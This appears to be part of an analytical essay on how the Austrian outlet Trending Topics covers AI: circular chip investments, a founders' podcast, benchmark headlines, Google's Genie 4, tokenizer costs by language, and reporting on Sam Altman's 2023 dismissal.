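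When Nvidia announced a $100 billion investment in OpenAI, Kahn (2025), Fortune's AI editor, described investors' unease about "circular" deals, in which a supplier gives its customer money, the customer buys the supplier's products, and the supplier reports higher revenue. RTÉ traced a longer loop in which OpenAI promised Oracle $300 billion for data centre capacity, Oracle ordered chips from Nvidia, and Nvidia invested in OpenAI. Revenue multiples magnify the effect. If the market values a supplier at 20 times revenue, $3 billion of sales it financed itself can support $60 billion of valuation.

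Meta is a mild example. Nvidia bought only 8% of the new shares, and $3 billion would have covered less than three weeks of even Meta's 2025 capital spending, which Futurism put at over $60 billion. Meta also has a large advertising business and could buy the chips without Nvidia's help, which OpenAI could never do.

Both October headlines sound more relaxed about AI prices than "Bubble.AI" did. The FTX headline treats a paper valuation as money that somebody lost, and the Meta headline uses "record" where a sceptic might have written "circular". But both headlines are from news reports, so without a later analysis from the outlet to compare with the one from 2024, the milder tone may reflect only the difference between news and analysis.

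## News reports and podcasts on AI companies, risk and Europe

Steinschaden's own opinions are probably easiest to find in "Wasner + Steinschaden", a podcast about AI that he makes with the entrepreneur Clemens Wasner. Wasner runs enliteAI, a Viennese company that builds AI systems for businesses, and co-founded AI Austria, an association that promotes AI. His name is in the podcast's title, so he is presumably a regular co-host.

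The podcast had reached episode 28 by October 2026, so it would have started around April 2026 if weekly or around October 2025 if fortnightly. Both dates are after newsrooms.ai bought Trending Topics, which means both men probably had a business interest in AI from the first episode. Both gain when European managers worry about falling behind, because Wasner sells AI projects to companies and Steinschaden co-owns a firm that sells AI software.

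Episode 28 is called "Aus Sicht von Nvidia ist Europa auf Entwicklungsland-Level" ("From Nvidia's point of view, Europe is at the level of a developing country"). The title attributes the opinion to Nvidia, but it doesn't show which of the two men phrased it that way, or whether Steinschaden agreed, disagreed or only wanted to provoke debate, so it can't be taken as his own view of Europe. The other 27 episodes aren't documented well enough to attribute any statement in them to either man. Steinschaden's best-documented statement on generative AI is therefore still the line about a "new foundation of digital communication" in the promotional announcement of the 2025 takeover.

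### Nvidia's two messages about Europe

In public Nvidia is much friendlier. In *NVIDIA CEO Drops the Blueprint for Europe's AI Boom*, a post on the company's blog, Caulfield summed up a June 2025 speech in Paris by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, with the line "Europe isn't just adopting AI — it's building it." Huang described AI as an "intelligence infrastructure" that every country would use. In the post, Nvidia promised Europe "sovereign clouds", meaning computing services under local control, and data centres full of Nvidia chips.

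The podcast title and the speech can both be right. Huang also said in Paris that Europe's AI computing capacity would grow tenfold within two years, and growth that fast is easiest from a small base. Konstantin Pilz and colleagues, working with the research group Epoch AI, estimated in 2025 that the United States had about 75% of the world's AI supercomputer performance and China 15%, which left about 10% for Europe and all other countries combined. Their data covered at most a fifth of the world's capacity.

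Tenfold growth would not close such a gap. Pilz and colleagues found that the performance of the leading AI supercomputers doubled every nine months, which is a little more than sixfold in two years. If the world's total capacity grew at that rate and Europe started with 5% of it, tenfold growth in Europe over those two years would raise its share to about 8%.

Nvidia has a commercial reason both to praise governments for what they are building and to warn them that they are far behind. Governments like the praise, and those that believe the warning may order more chips, so neither message is neutral evidence.

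The comparison with a developing country also depends on what one measures. *Physical AI für deutsche Fabriken* (Weiss, 2026), published in a German engineering newspaper in the same month as the podcast, discusses AI that can interpret the physical world. Weiss argued that for users of this AI, the decisive question is who can connect it with industrial processes. European machine builders know those processes well, so they may be in a better position than a count of data centres suggests, though they would probably still buy the chips from Nvidia.

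### Three headlines and their sources

Comparing the outlet's news headlines with the tests and announcements they report on is a limited check, because the articles may include what the headlines leave out.

"Artificial Analysis: Neuer KI-Index straft Open-Weight-Modelle ab" ("New AI index punishes open-weight models") was about the Intelligence Index, a ranking of language models. The testing company Artificial Analysis (2026) released version 5 of the index on 27 October 2026. It combines nine tests into one score, with knowledge work, coding, science and general ability each counting for a quarter. For the first time, most of the score (60%) came from tests whose questions or answers are secret. Public test questions can end up in a model's training data, and the model may then do well because it has already seen the answers.

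The gap between the leading model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, and the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, grew from 3 points on the old version of the benchmark to 12 on the new one. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58 on both versions. *Aufholjagd 🐉 Kimi K3.1 Pro rückt Claude Opus 5.5 auf die Pelle* (Schock, 2026) reported a score of 55 for Kimi K3.1 Pro on the old version. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 46 on the new one.

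"Punishes" is misleading because the index does not deduct points for open weights. More likely, public questions inflated Kimi's old score, or Kimi is weaker at the long practical tasks that count for more in version 5. *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线* (杨, 2026), a Chinese trade report, mentions both changes in explaining the wider gap. Artificial Analysis made them at the same time, so the total scores cannot separate their effects. The two versions also use different scales, so Kimi's nine-point drop does not measure a loss of ability.

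In another respect the headline was too mild. Moonshot had promised to release Kimi's weights by 4 November, so nobody could download them yet on the day of the ranking. The best downloadable models were DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GLM-5.3, also Chinese, with 32 points each, 26 behind the leader. Even Claude Haiku 5.5, one of Anthropic's small, cheap models, scored 36. Kimi has since appeared at the top of Artificial Analysis' *Vergleich großer KI-Modelle mit offenen Gewichten (>150B)*, together with Tencent's Hy4, so Moonshot apparently kept its promise.

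Open-weight models did better on the new coding test, FrontierCode 2.0. Its 132 tasks come from real software projects, and it measures whether the person in charge of a project would accept the model's change. A change that fails any essential check scores zero. According to 杨, DeepSeek's model scored 28%, ahead of Google's Gemini 4 Argon at 25.7%. But the test counts for only 15% of the index. If the index is a plain weighted average, DeepSeek's lead on the test amounts to about a third of a point. Gemini was 18 points ahead overall.

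Many customers find the weaker models good enough. On 19 October heise online (2026) reported that open-weight models were handling more than 70% of all tokens (the pieces of text that a language model processes) in an index published by Vercel, whose gateway passes software developers' requests on to different models. The figure covers only Vercel's customers and measures volume, not spending or difficulty. Developers may well send bulk work to a cheap model and hard problems to Claude. Still, a reader choosing a model needs this figure as well as the ranking. It is also more favourable than the ranking to the outlet's owner, whose eustella runs on open-weight models.

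The second headline, "Genie 4: Googles Weltmodell baut begehbare Welten mit Soundtrack" ("Google's world model builds walkable worlds with a soundtrack"), announced a product. A world model generates surroundings that a user can move through. It computes each new picture from the earlier pictures and the user's latest movement, so the world is generated as the user explores it. "Builds" is therefore a little loose, but the rest of the headline is accurate. Genie 4 adds music, noises and dialogue in real time. The headline also avoids the superlatives in Google DeepMind's product page, *Genie 4*, where the product is described as the "most realistic and interactive world model yet".

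Trending Topics left out who could use Genie 4, which is an important omission, though it did not promise wider access than there was. Gangwar (2026), in *Google's Genie 4 lets you build worlds that sound and move*, reported on 28 October that only selected testers had access. The headline of News.at's *Ein Satz genügt* (2026) described worlds "die man sofort betreten kann" ("that you can enter at once"). This was untrue for nearly all of its readers, although the summary under the headline said the article would also look at the model's limits. Google opened Genie 4 to subscribers of its AI Ultra plan on 18 November. According to Schock (2026), in *Genie 4*, the announcement gave neither prices nor a list of countries, which would matter more to an Austrian games studio than the sound.

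Unlike the other two, "Tokenizer-Steuer: Warum KI in vielen Sprachen mehr kostet als auf Englisch" ("Tokenizer tax: why AI costs more in many languages than in English") explains a lasting problem. Before a language model processes text, a program called a tokenizer splits it into tokens. Developers usually build the tokenizer's vocabulary by repeatedly merging the letter combinations that occur most often in a large sample of text. The sample is mostly English, so a common English word tends to become one token, while a long German compound becomes several. In some scripts, a single character can take more than one token. AI labs charge software developers by the token, so the same content costs more in German than in English.

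In 2023, Aleksandar Petrov and colleagues ran translations of the same sentences through 17 tokenizers and found that some languages needed up to 15 times as many tokens as others. With the tokenizer of GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, even German needed about 50% more tokens than English, so a job that cost €100 in English would have cost about €150 in German.

The premium has since shrunk for some languages. When OpenAI introduced a new tokenizer in May 2024, it published the token counts for a sample text. The count fell from 145 to 33 in Gujarati, an Indian language, and from 27 to 24 in English, so Gujarati went from needing 5.4 times as many tokens as English to 1.4 times as many. One short text is weak evidence about a whole language, but the change shows that the premium depends on how a company designs its tokenizer.

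"Tax" is a fair metaphor if readers remember that the AI lab collects the money and that probably nobody intended the charge. The word does not fit flat-rate subscribers, who pay the same in every language but may reach their usage limit sooner. Newsrooms.ai is a customer of several AI labs, so it presumably pays the premium too.

### Altman's dismissal and AI safety

Much less is known about how Trending Topics has covered risk. Sam Altman's dismissal as OpenAI's chief executive on 17 November 2023 is the obvious test case, because journalists could report it as a story about safety, business or personal power. DW's *Sam Altman* (2023) reported that the board acted after a "deliberate review process". The only reason the board gave was that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with it. He was back within five days, after most of the staff threatened to leave.

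Many people suspected a dispute about safety, since OpenAI's non-profit board was supposed to put humanity's interests before profit. The company's managers denied it. *The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In*, a newsletter article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, quotes a memo in which the chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, ruled out malfeasance and any connection with finances, business, safety or security. He called the affair "a breakdown in communication between Sam and the board". A law firm that OpenAI hired reached a similar conclusion in March 2024.

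Helen Toner, one of the board members who had voted to remove Altman, said in May 2024 that he had repeatedly given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. Her account is compatible with the denial, because the board may have had no particular dangerous product in mind and still have decided that it could not supervise safety under a chief executive it did not trust. An article that presented the week purely as a boardroom fight or as a rescue from dangerous AI would have missed this possibility.

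No documented article shows which of these stories Trending Topics told. Nor does any show whether or how it covered the EU's AI Act, the 2024 law that regulates AI systems according to their risk, or the safety incidents and calls to slow development in 2026. The headlines known from October 2026 are about prices, products and tests, but there are too few of them to show that the outlet neglected safety. Its view of regulation remains unknown.

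### AI labs in the headlines

The portrayal of individual companies is easier to describe, though the evidence for each is often a single item. "Bubble.AI", from mid-2024, presents OpenAI as an expensive investment that still has to deliver a lot of growth. The October 2026 report on FTX presents Anthropic as an investment worth a fortune that its owner sold too soon. Commentary from early 2023 describes Google as a strong incumbent, and the Genie report describes it as an inventor.

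Chinese labs get little visibility even where they matter most. The three models that led the index all came from China, but the headline refers only to "open-weight models". That term is correct and avoids turning a software test into a contest between nations, but the origin matters to a European company choosing a model. Running a Chinese model on a server in Frankfurt keeps the company's data in Europe, but the model still reflects its developer's training decisions, including which political subjects it avoids.

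The podcast title describes Europe as far behind. No comparable report on a European AI lab such as Mistral is documented. The clearest promotion of a European product on the October front page was the sponsored item about eustella.

### The European business angle

Trending Topics has good reason to cover AI from the point of view of European business. Its readers are founders and managers who have to decide which models to buy, and American coverage often leaves out information they need. The report on tokenizers, for example, covers the extra cost of using German, which people in San Francisco can easily overlook but customers in Vienna pay on every bill. Readers also need to know whether a product is available in Austria and where it processes data. A podcast guest who installs AI systems for a living can also correct what the AI labs promise.

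This angle gives too much weight to people who buy or sell AI. Employees whose work changes, authors whose texts end up in training data and users who get bad advice from a chatbot are not customers in the same sense, so their problems can easily become side issues. The comparison with a developing country also risks making more computing power the goal before anyone has asked what Europe would use it for or where the electricity would come from. Regulation tends to look like a handicap in a story about catching up, regardless of the harm it may prevent.
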